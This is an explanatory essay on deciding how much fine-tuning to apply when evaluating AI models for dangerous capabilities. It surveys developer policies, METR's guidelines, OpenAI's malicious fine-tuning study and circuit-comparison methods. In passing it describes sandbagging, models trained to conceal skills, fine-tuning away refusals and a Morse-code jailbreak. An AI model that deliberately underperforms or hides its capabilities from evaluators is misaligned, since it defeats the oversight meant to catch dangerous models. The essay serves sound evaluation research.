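# Mechanistic criteria for deciding how much fine-tuning to apply in dangerous-capability evaluations

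## What does an elicitation rule have to decide?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would enable severe harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Developers and government institutes run these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs and whether to release it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, describes the usual method. The developer sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which access to the model would significantly increase someone's power to cause severe harm. Evaluators cannot ethically test whether a novice with a chatbot really builds a weapon, so they measure performance on proxy tasks. These include multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedure, computer tasks that the model attempts with tools,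 and trials in which people try something difficult with the model's help.

Developers mostly use the results to argue that a model that does badly on the proxy tasks lacks the capability and needs no special safeguards. Shah and colleagues call the structured version of this argument an inability safety case. Its weak point is that a model may also score low because the evaluators did not get it to do a task it can do. Work done to rule out this possibility is called elicitation, and it includes better prompts, tools, supporting software (scaffolding) and further training. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists proper elicitation among the things an assessment's validity depends on.

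### Why prompting can miss an ability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, borrow a distinction from linguistics between competence and performance. Their example is a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He will make mistakes in a badly lit room, but he has not lost the ability. Similarly, a language model's score depends partly on the wording of the prompt, the procedure for sampling the output, and even the way the software splits text into tokens (the word fragments that a model processes).

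The effects of elicitation can be large. Glazunov and Brand (2024), cited by Shah and colleagues, raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times with tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently produced bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code. People discovered this only after the system's release. Evaluators can't try every prompt, and they would have no particular reason to try Morse code.

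A measured failure rate therefore depends on both the model and the test procedure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that evaluators need a positive control to treat a null result as evidence. This control is a reference model known to have the capability, which lets them check how often their procedure elicits it.

Prompting cannot fix some failures. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal scores the same as ignorance. A model that has had only its initial training may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. A model may also sandbag, or perform below its ability, either by its own strategy or because someone trained it to (experimenters have deliberately built such models). Fine-tuning can overcome all of these problems. An attacker with a stolen or downloaded model would also fine-tune it, since, as Shah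 and colleagues note, fine-tuning easily removes current safeguards.

### What fine-tuning does to a model

A language model computes its output using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Pretraining sets these weights by having the model predict the next token over a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, more specific dataset. At each step, the training software measures the error in the model's output, calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce that error, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. The procedure is the same whether the step brings out a skill the model already had or builds a new one.

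In supervised fine-tuning the data consist of prompts $x$ paired with model answers $y$. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give the quantity to minimise, which for $N$ demonstrations comes to

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $(x_i, y_i)$ for the $i$-th demonstration and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model gives to its answer. In words: adjust the weights until the demonstrated answers become likely.

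Reinforcement learning supplies no answers to copy. The model produces its own, a grader gives each a reward $R$, and training makes high-reward answers more frequent. A penalty of strength $\beta$ usually keeps the new model close to the original, $p_0$. Li and Liu show that the best solution under this penalty is

$$q^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y|x)\, \exp\!\left[\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right],$$

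with $Z(x)$ there only to make the probabilities sum to one. Every answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. An answer that starts out a million times rarer than its rival overtakes it once its reward is higher by about $13.8\beta$ (13.8 being the natural logarithm of a million). So reinforcement can turn a behaviour that no ordinary test would have shown into the model's usual behaviour, although nobody has given it a worked solution. In practice there is a floor, because training can reward only answers that the model actually produces.

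The name of a fine-tuning method does not establish whether it taught the model new behaviour or drew out behaviour it already had. People often describe supervised fine-tuning as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery, but Li and Liu reject the idea that either method only teaches while the other only draws out. Supervised demonstrations may repeat what the model already does fairly well, or they may contain solutions from a stronger model that it would never have reached alone. Reinforcement learning may reweight existing behaviour or, combined with search and tools, produce behaviour that was previously out of reach.

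### The trivialization problem

Suppose evaluators give a model 200 short programs, each with a security flaw, and ask for the number of the flawed line. The model gets none right under any prompt they try. They then fine-tune it on other programs with the answers attached, and it succeeds. This could take 1 example, 1,000 examples, or 10 million.

If any ability that further training can reach counts as the model's own, the model is dangerous in all three versions. But then nearly every model has nearly every ability, because with enough data and computing power, training can install almost anything that a network of that size can hold. This is the trivialization objection to unlimited fine-tuning. An ability that appears after training on ten million examples may be due more to the examples than to the original model. Harding and Sharadin argue that fine-tuning yields a different model,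 because tuning an old model is no different in kind from training a new one that happens to start from the old one's weights.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* raises the same worry in statistical terms. A procedure that brings out a behaviour very often when the hazard is present provides no evidence about the hazard if it does so equally often when the hazard is absent. If fine-tuning on 10 million examples makes capable and incapable models succeed alike, success no longer distinguishes them.

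Refusing to count any fine-tuning is no better. In the first version of the story, the model needed fine-tuning on only one example. Most likely, it could already find the flaws but described them in prose, while the scoring script looked for a number. An evaluator who ignores the model's success after fine-tuning would certify it as harmless because of a formatting error. The evaluator would also wrongly certify a model that can find the flaws but refuses to.

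The evaluator wants to know whether fine-tuning revealed a capability the model already had or created a new one. The number of training examples offers some evidence: one example looks like revealing, 10 million looks like creating, and people would disagree about 1,000. But the number doesn't define the distinction, and it can mislead at both ends. If the task were to state an unpublished access code, one example would create the whole ability. If someone had trained a model extensively to conceal a skill, recovering it might take a great many examples, and all of that training would still only reveal the skill. Harding and Sharadin are about right to treat success after very little training, relative to the original training, as indirect evidence that the model already had the ability.

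Sharper definitions exist, though none removes the difficulty. A definition that credited a model with anything it could possibly output would be too loose. Harding and Sharadin show this with an imaginary program that picks every token at random. It could print the correct answer to any question by luck, but nobody would say it was able to answer. Li and Liu note that real language models also give almost any string of tokens some probability above zero. They therefore define "accessible support" as the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. Behaviours in a "basin" appear under ordinary sampling, and those in a "tail" appear if one samples often enough. Others sit behind a "barrier" of unlikely intermediate steps. Li and Liu count training as elicitation if it reweights behaviours inside the accessible support, and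 as creation if it enlarges that support.

This picture is helpful, but Li and Liu acknowledge that what counts as accessible varies with the computing budget. They offer the notion as a diagnostic idea with no unique way to estimate it. An evaluator can't use the definition to decide how much effort to apply, because using it requires choosing the effort first. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers other operational definitions of teaching and eliciting, based on a measure from information theory.

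Some cases are mixed. The model in the example might read code well and recognise most kinds of flaw, but fail to track which parts of memory a program has already released. Fine-tuning on a thousand examples could teach it that one missing skill. The resulting capability would not be clearly "revealed" or "conferred", but a usable rule still has to cover it.

### Two kinds of stopping rule

Under one kind of rule, evaluators set a cap on data, computing power, money or working time (say, 1% of the cost of the original training) and count any success within the cap, however it came about. With a cap of 2,000 examples, the flaw-finding model counts as dangerous in the versions with 1 and 1,000 examples but not in the version with 10 million. Such a cap is easy to state in advance, and a developer can base it on attackers' likely resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*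 (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to scale elicitation to the resources of the actors it is worried about. It gives the commitment a fairly good mark, 75%, but asks for specifics such as the amount of computing power for fine-tuning.

The other kind of rule bases the decision to stop fine-tuning on what it has changed inside the model. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) gives a definition that illustrates this. Suppose a model acquired a capability $f$ in pretraining, and fine-tuning on far less data turns it into $g \circ f$, so that the model computes $f$ and then applies an additional step $g$ to the result. If $g \circ f$ gives correct outputs across the task's whole range of inputs, $f$ is "strongly relevant" to the task. If it works on the fine-tuning data but fails more widely, for instance because $f$ picks up an accidental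 feature of the examples, $f$ is only "weakly relevant". In the running example, $f$ might locate the flaw and $g$ might print the line number where the scoring script expects it. Evidence that the tuned model works this way would support counting its success as the original model's own, whether fine-tuning took 10 examples or 10,000.

The two rules give different answers exactly when the number of examples is misleading. An effort limit counts the access code as the model's own knowledge and may miss the well-hidden skill. A mechanistic test, which uses the model's weights or activations, could in principle classify both correctly. Harding and Sharadin's philosophical account allows a test's success conditions to refer to a model's internal states, and it holds that behaviour alone often cannot establish what the model is doing.

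### Looking inside the model

*Activations* are the intermediate numbers that a model computes between input and output. Text passes through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of these numbers, often thousands long, for every token. Unlike the model's weights, activations change with each input. Fine-tuning alters the weights, so a model given the same program before and after fine-tuning will generally produce different activations, which researchers can compare.

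A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on a task. The components are typically attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward blocks, which transform the information at each position. Researchers grade a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that it keeps when the rest of the network is disabled. If the tuned model finds 90% of the flaws and the circuit alone finds 81%, faithfulness is 90%. Comparing the circuits from before and after fine-tuning is an obvious test for reuse, but a model that fails the task before fine-tuning has no successful behaviour for a circuit to account for.

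*Ablation* means disabling a component and measuring how performance changes. The researcher replaces the component's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and runs the task again. A drop in performance suggests that the model relied on that component, but this inference can be wrong. Other components may compensate for the missing one, which hides its importance. Zeros may also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, which exaggerates the component's importance.

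*Patching* copies activations from one run into another. For example, researchers can run a model on a program with a flaw and save the activations of one component. They then run the model on a repaired copy of the program, replacing that component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now reports the repaired flaw, the component carries the relevant information. Researchers can also patch between two models of the same design, for example from the fine-tuned model into the original, to see which changed component makes the difference.

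A *probe* is a simple classifier, often no more than a weighted sum, that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. They might record the original model's activations on 1,000 programs, train the probe on some of them to distinguish flawed programs from sound ones, and test it on the rest. If it succeeds, the information was present before any fine-tuning, though the model may not have used it. The trivialization problem also applies to probes, on a smaller scale. With enough capacity and training data, a probe can learn to find the flaws itself, and its success is then weak evidence about the model. Researchers keep probes simple for this reason.

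### Google DeepMind on how much is enough

Shah and colleagues set the target of elicitation at the score a model would reach with post-training enhancement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". They acknowledge that a model's performance can always be improved further, "so there is no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done". They consider putting in more quality-weighted effort than any attacker would, but judge this probably too conservative and a poor use of safety effort. They leave the right amount as an open question. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy also treated it as open in early 2025, when it requested research proposals on how to quantify elicitation effort and whether supervised fine-tuning can reliably fix under-elicitation and sandbagging.

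Google has since said somewhat more in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026. The company says it seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" in its evaluations, to cover the systems that people will likely build with the model. The passage does not quantify "appropriate" or mention fine-tuning by name. Google also accepts there that other actors may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than it puts into assessing risk, and says evaluations must therefore be conservative.

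Google makes a partial exception for the use of AI in AI research. It expects no other group to work much harder than it does in this area, so it may also judge a model by how far its own research has sped up. This shortcut is sensible where the developer is the most motivated user, but it is not available for weapons or cyberattacks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has a section on elicitation and a separate heading for deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google thus reports on elicitation for a particular model, while its general framework leaves the amount to judgement.

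## What limits on fine-tuning do evaluators use now?

Google leaves the amount of elicitation to judgement, whereas Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at first specified a number. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more capable (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). For an ASL-3 model, the company had to protect the weights against theft by non-state attackers, and it could not release the model until experts had tried hard to get it to help cause a catastrophe and failed.

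A model counted as ASL-3 if it reached either of two thresholds, immediately or after post-training that cost less than 1% of the total training cost. One threshold was a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what search engines and textbooks already allow. The other was early signs that the model could replicate itself without human help. Post-training included the best versions of fine-tuning, scaffolding, tool use and prompt engineering Anthropic knew of.

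Anthropic thought that an attacker who stole a model could almost certainly fine-tune away its safety training within the 1% limit, so refusing requests did not keep a model out of ASL-3. The company wanted the level to reflect the model's "underlying knowledge and abilities". That is close to asking what fine-tuning would reveal, whereas the 1% clause counts any success that costs less than the limit.

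The clause was also a definition, and it did not require evaluators to spend the full 1%. If a model failed after they spent 0.05%, it might still have succeeded at 0.9%, which would have made it ASL-3 without anyone knowing. To fix this, Anthropic required elicitation close to the best it could do, but it conceded that nobody can yet put a true upper bound on a generative model's capabilities.

### The interval and the buffer

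For models that were still growing, Anthropic promised to evaluate after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power that the same performance would have required without improvements in training technique. It also designed its tests to warn early, with a safety buffer of 6x.

Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a 6x buffer, the warning tests trigger at 100. In the worst case, evaluators test the model just before it reaches 100, find nothing, and test again just before 400. The tests then trigger about a third short of the danger point, which leaves room for training to continue during the evaluation.

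The 1% clause covers what someone could later do to a given model, while the buffer covers how much the model itself will improve before the next test. Anthropic also promised to evaluate every three months, because better fine-tuning methods and tools can raise a model's performance without further pretraining.

The policy had smaller effort limits for individual tasks. Anthropic allowed roughly $1,000 of computing per attempt, to match eight hours of a human expert's time. A task counted as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that a model with a 10% success rate could easily be improved. The company planned to train the model beforehand on tasks similar to, but different from, the test tasks. Such training could reveal an ability or teach one, and the policy included no method for telling which had happened.

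### What 1% buys

Take a model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six of these per weight per token: two to compute the output and four to work out and apply the corrections. With $N$ weights and $D$ tokens, the training run therefore takes

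$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

One percent of this is $6.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Fine-tuning takes $6N$, or $4.2 \times 10^{11}$, FLOP per token, so one percent is enough for 150 billion tokens. At about three words to four tokens, that would fill 375,000 textbooks of 300,000 words each. This calculation counts only computing, but Anthropic wrote of total training cost, which could include salaries and data.

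In the three versions of the earlier example, the model failed to find security flaws until evaluators fine-tuned it on one program, 1,000 programs or 10 million programs. If each program and its answer take up 1,000 tokens, the two larger training sets compare with the cap as follows.

| Fine-tuning run | Tokens | FLOP | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples | 1 million | $4.2 \times 10^{14+3}$ | 0.000007% |
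| 10 million examples | 10 billion | $4.2 \times 10^{21}$ | 0.07% |
| The 1% cap | 150 billion | $6.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 1% |

Even the 10-million-example version, which looked like a clear case of teaching, uses only a fifteenth of the allowance. The model would count as dangerous under the 1% rule in all three versions, so the rule does little to resolve the trivialization objection. A developer could teach a model a whole specialised subject with 150 billion well-chosen tokens.

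This budget would also allow a lot of reinforcement learning. The model has to generate its answers before it can learn from them, which adds about two operations per weight per token. The budget would then cover about 112 billion tokens, or 11 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each. If evaluators used all the attempts on one problem, a solution that the model finds once in a million tries would come up about 11 times, and training could start to reinforce it.

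Because the limit is a percentage of training cost, it rises with the developer's spending, even though that spending does not give people who might misuse the model any more money. One percent of a $50 million training run is $500,000, and one percent of a $1 billion run is $10 million.

### From a percentage to an attacker

Anthropic dropped the 1% figure and the 6x buffer in version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had found that specific methods can go out of date when new research appears. It replaced them with a general requirement to match the efforts expected of potential adversaries and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect the results. Anthropic added that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the right buffer size with confidence.

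The changelog describes the old rule as "using 1% of compute for elicitation". The 2023 text referred to total cost, not compute, and used the figure to define a dangerous model, whereas the changelog treats it as an amount to spend on testing. Two evaluators could have read the rule differently, and one might have fine-tuned far more than the other.

Anthropic also reviewed how well it had followed the policy in its first year, and reported that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, it had not designed the evaluations to establish the 6x buffer and had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. Still, the missing techniques are inexpensive and any competent attacker would try them, yet a generous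 cost limit had not ensured that evaluators used them. The latest round of tests had also come three days late because the teams were still improving their elicitation. Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds to six months so that teams would not have to rush.

Under the attacker standard in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, evaluators had to show that researchers, "when given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers", could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. They had to assume that attackers might steal the weights, and therefore had to test versions without safety training. They also had to consider the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker. At minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

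This minimum covers only the failures that most obviously hide an ability, and it does not require training the model in biology or hacking. Whether to go further depended on the attacker the evaluators had in mind. The policy described that attacker only loosely, through the methods open to "a moderately resourced group" that has no confidential information and builds no large custom infrastructure. That description could fit a group that spends $20,000 or one that spends $2 million.

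Version 2.2 did require Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. The company left some margin for later fine-tuning by customers or people who stole the model, but acknowledged that the effects were very difficult to estimate. It measured progress in elicitation in calendar months because it had no better unit.

Anthropic has since removed even this wording. It announced a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026 and presented the new measures as a way to increase transparency and accountability (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, sets no limit on fine-tuning. Anthropic says in it that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk and publishes its evidence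 and reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months.

Readers of these reports therefore have to judge the elicitation case by case. In its section on misaligned models, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic lists among the limitations the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than it believes. Outside reviewers may look at such claims, but the policy requires a full external review only when a report covers models above the threshold for automated AI research and significant redactions keep the public from assessing it. Anthropic's oversight trust can also request one.

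### METR's failure categories

METR (then called ARC Evals), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, advised Anthropic on the 2023 policy, which called for a human to read the transcripts of failed tasks and work out why the model had failed. METR developed the idea in its 2024 guidelines for capability elicitation, which divide failures into three groups. A *spurious* failure is one that modest further work would probably fix, such as a refusal. A *real* failure reflects a lack of ability. A *tradeoff* is a problem that evaluators can reduce only by making something else worse.

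Evaluators improve the model's performance on a development set of tasks, where they may look at the failures and adjust the prompts, tools and training as they like. They keep a separate test set for the final measurement. If they tuned the model on the test tasks, a high score might mean only that it had learned those tasks.

Suppose the flaw-finding model fails on 100 programs in the development set. The evaluators read the transcripts and find 35 refusals, 25 answers that the scoring script could not read, 20 cases where the model lost track of which memory the program had released, 10 where it misunderstood the programming language, and 10 where it ran out of space before reaching an answer. The refusals and unreadable answers are spurious. The memory errors and misunderstandings look real. Running out of space may be a tradeoff, if longer answers also give the model more chances to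 abandon a correct one.

METR lets evaluators stop once they have fixed the spurious problems among the top five causes of failure, however much work that takes. In the example, they would train away the refusals, correct the answer format, and then run the model on the test set. If the model refuses again on the new programs, the fix was too narrow and the score is still too low.

This suits the problem better than a percentage of cost because it depends on the reason for each failure. Evaluators train a model for as long as it takes to stop it refusing, but they don't have to teach it skills it lacks. However, they have to identify the reason from the transcript, and an error in tracking memory looks much the same whether the model lacks the skill, has it but seldom uses it, or makes the mistake on purpose.

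Defining a spurious failure as one that is easy to fix is also somewhat circular. If 1,000 examples were enough to teach the model to track memory, the failure would count as spurious because that is very little training, even though the model had to learn something it did not know. Deciding which failures are spurious therefore already relies on an unwritten limit on training effort.

METR acknowledges that it did not confirm the categories experimentally. The categories reflect which failures experienced evaluators expect to be easy or hard to fix. One could test them by sorting the failures first, giving each group the same small amount of fine-tuning, and seeing which failures disappear. A good result would show that evaluators can predict the effort required, but not whether the training had revealed a skill the model already had or taught it a new one.

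### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In 2025, before releasing the weights of its two gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to estimate what a capable attacker could do with them. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Wallace and colleagues call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing.

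The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. They then trained it in the dangerous domains. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and gave the model a web browser. For cybersecurity, they had it solve "capture the flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

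OpenAI compared the resulting models with other open models and with o3, its own closed model. OpenAI's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards at the "High" capability level, and the company had already judged o3 to be below that level in both domains. The maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss performed worse than o3. In biology, it was at most slightly better than existing open models. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

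Rewarding compliance, the first part of the training, teaches the model almost nothing about viruses, so a gain from it is good evidence of an ability that refusals had hidden. A gain from the second part could come from either a hidden ability or a new one. With the browser, a model may also do better because it has looked something up. The headline comparison with o3 uses the model after both parts of the training, with the browser, and does not separate their effects. Separating them would require comparing scores after each stage, with and without the browser.

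OpenAI's decision did not depend much on whether the training revealed abilities or conferred them. Training that did both had failed to bring the model up to o3's level, so training that only revealed abilities would presumably have failed too. A low score after generous fine-tuning is therefore useful evidence even if nobody knows what the fine-tuning did. If the model passes the threshold, however, and the rule is to count only abilities it had before fine-tuning, the evaluator needs to know where the ability came from.

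The study also shows how far an attacker's budget can be from 1% of a model's training cost. OpenAI reported that training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, this comes to $4.2 million, and 1% of that is $42,000. The smallest seven-figure budget, $1 million, would be nearly a quarter of the original computing cost, so evaluators following the 1% rule would have done too little fine-tuning. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the same $1 million would be only 0.1%, and evaluators following the rule would do ten times too much fine-tuning to match this attacker.

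### What companies and governments ask for

OpenAI's general rule, in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, also refers to an attacker, as the company aims to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could extract. It tests with the most capable settings, the best available scaffolding and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. Fine-tuning depends on the access people will have, and OpenAI gives the release of weights as a case that calls for it. It treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. Google's framework is vaguer and refers to "appropriate" augmentations.

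Company rules of this kind have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises both under-elicitation and deception by the model, including sandbagging, and lists fine-tuning as one of the available techniques. Developers must at least match the realistic abilities of people who might misuse the model, and the tools and scaffolding that ordinary users will have.

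The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a 2025 protocol for designing and reporting elicitation experiments. The protocol does not set a general limit on fine-tuning, but it helps readers compare results, which they can do only if both teams have recorded what they tried.

None of these texts specifies an amount of fine-tuning. Under a "state of the art" standard, an evaluator could stop at 1,000 examples or continue to 100,000, and a "realistic" attacker could be a student or a criminal group with several engineers. The attacker standard limits effort only when someone specifies the attacker's money, skill, data and time, as Wallace and colleagues partly did.

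The one exact figure for fine-tuning in EU guidance determines who must carry out a model provider's legal duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-weight model, a third is $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or 5 trillion tokens. Far less training could give a model a dangerous skill, so this cutoff would be a very poor limit for elicitation.

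### How well effort limits work

A numerical cap has practical advantages. Evaluators can announce it before seeing any results, which makes it harder to stop early when a model is about to fail a safety test. An outside auditor can check it against training logs and invoices. It requires no theory of how the model works, and it applies to any model evaluators can fine-tune. Someone could still comply with the cap while using poor data or badly chosen settings, so an auditor would have to check the quality of the work as well as the amount.

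Limiting fine-tuning to what an attacker's resources allow also makes sense. If a plausible group could turn a stolen model into a weapons adviser for $1 million, that possibility deserves attention. This reasoning applies less well to other dangers, such as a model that might sabotage its developer's research, because they don't require an outsider to fine-tune the model.

The main weakness is that the numbers are arbitrary. Anthropic's 2023 policy doesn't explain why the limit was 1% rather than 0.1% or 5%. For the model above, 0.1% would allow 15 billion tokens and 5% would allow 750 billion. A limit based on an attacker's budget is easier to justify, but people who agree on that principle may still disagree by a factor of 100 about the amount. The choice between two reasonable limits could therefore determine whether a model is judged safe or dangerous.

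The unit used to set the limit also matters. Suppose specialists write 10,000 demonstrations at $100 each, and each one is 1,000 tokens long. The data cost $1 million, but training the 70-billion-weight model on them once takes only about $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, or roughly three hours on a single modern chip. This training would be negligible under a cap on computing, but a cap on money might rule it out. Under a cap on the number of examples, the specialists' demonstrations would count the same as 10,000 pages from the web. Tests of how quickly a model learns are meant to provide more information than a total does, but they also depend on the choice of data.

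Finally, a fixed cap goes out of date, as Anthropic found. If a new method achieves the same result with a tenth of the compute, a 1% cap allows what would previously have required 10%. An evaluator concerned with attackers should then change the verdict on an old model, because attackers can do more with it. But the change makes no sense if the evaluator wants to know what the model could already do, because the new method hasn't changed the model's original weights.

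## Can comparing circuits show whether fine-tuning reused an existing mechanism?

Some research groups have compared a model's circuits before and after fine-tuning to try to find out where an improvement comes from. If the same circuit does the task both times, the improvement seems to come from a mechanism that pretraining had already built. If the tuned model uses a different circuit, fine-tuning probably built part of the ability.

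### The steps of the test

Suppose the flaw-finding model finds some security flaws before fine-tuning and more afterwards. Researchers first look for the circuit in the original model. They patch activations from a run on a repaired program into a run on the flawed one, one component at a time, and measure how much the answer worsens. The components with the largest effects form a first draft of the circuit, and the researchers then remove any that add little.

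Next, they run this circuit unchanged in the fine-tuned model. "Unchanged" refers only to the list of components. If the list includes the third attention head in layer 21, the researchers keep that head in the tuned model, with whatever weights it has after training. They replace the output of every head that is not on the list with its average. Faithfulness is then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C)}{F(M)},$$

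where $F(M)$ is the full model's score and $F(C)$ is the circuit's.

A high value means that the old components are enough for most of the performance. The tuned model may still use others as well, so the researchers also search it from scratch for a circuit of its own and compare the two. The usual measure is Jaccard overlap,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of components (nodes) or of connections (edges) in the two circuits. Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. Two circuits of 100 heads that share 80 of them score 80/120, or 0.67.

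Finally, the researchers patch components from the tuned model into the original model, using the same prompt for both. If the original now answers as well as the tuned model, the improvement passes through the patched components.

A large model has far too many connections to patch separately. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains, exact patching needs a new run of the model for each component. Many researchers therefore use an approximation called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which scores all the connections together. Let $z_u$ be the output of component $u$ on the normal prompt and $z'_u$ its output on the altered one. Let $L$ measure how far the model's answer has moved from its normal answer. The score of the connection from $u$ to a later component $v$ is

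$$\text{score}(u \to v) = \left| (z'_u - z_u)^{\top} \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right) \right|,$$

where $\nabla_v L$ is the sensitivity of $L$ to the input of $v$. In words: take how much $u$'s output differs between the two prompts, and multiply it by how much that difference would affect the answer through $v$. The formula averages the sensitivity over $m$ points between the two prompts because a single point can mislead. If the answer hardly responds to small changes near the normal prompt but shifts sharply halfway to the altered one, a measurement at the normal prompt would give an important connection a score near zero.

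### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), the founding study, applied the test to Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it. The prompt describes seven objects in seven lettered boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q..."), and the model has to name the object in one of them. Guessing would be right 14% of the time.

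Vicuna-7B is Llama-7B fine-tuned on people's conversations with a chatbot. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B are Llama-7B fine-tuned on synthetic arithmetic problems. Goat's training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones, whereas FLoat's training changed all the weights. The arithmetic problems had nothing to do with boxes, yet both Goat and FLoat became clearly better at tracking objects.

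Prakash and colleagues worked backwards through Llama-7B from the output. They first found the attention heads that directly affected the answer, then the heads that fed into those, and so on, until they had 90 heads in four groups. They removed the heads that contributed little, which left a circuit of 72 of the model's 1,024 heads. They then ran this circuit in all four models.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, original circuit alone | Faithfulness |
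|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic (LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic (all weights) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored 0.01 or less, so the result is specific to these heads. Prakash and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning enhances the model's existing mechanism rather than fundamentally changing it.

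### How much of the gain the old circuit carries

A faithfulness of 0.89 does not mean that the old circuit accounts for 89% of the improvement. Most of the tuned model's accuracy was there before fine-tuning, and faithfulness counts it all. The relevant quantity for an evaluator is the share of the gain that remains when only the old circuit runs. Write $F_0$ for the original model's accuracy, $F_1$ for the tuned model's, and $F_1(C_0)$ for the accuracy of the original circuit inside the tuned model. For Goat-7B,

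$$\text{share} = \frac{F_1(C_0) - F_0}{F_1 - F_0} = \frac{0.73 - 0.66}{0.82 - 0.66} = \frac{0.07}{0.16} \approx 44\%.$$

For FLoat-7B the share is 38%. Turning off the other heads removes more than half of the improvement in both models. These percentages are rough because each accuracy was measured on 500 prompts and has a sampling error of about two percentage points. The circuit also includes all the feed-forward blocks, which hold most of the model's weights, so any improvement there counts towards the old circuit.

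If the old circuit had not improved at all, it would still have scored 0.66 in Goat-7B, for a faithfulness of 0.66/0.82, or 0.80. A rule that counted any faithfulness above 0.8 as reuse would therefore pass a model whose gain came almost entirely from other heads. Vicuna's 0.97 is even less informative, because Vicuna gained only 0.01.

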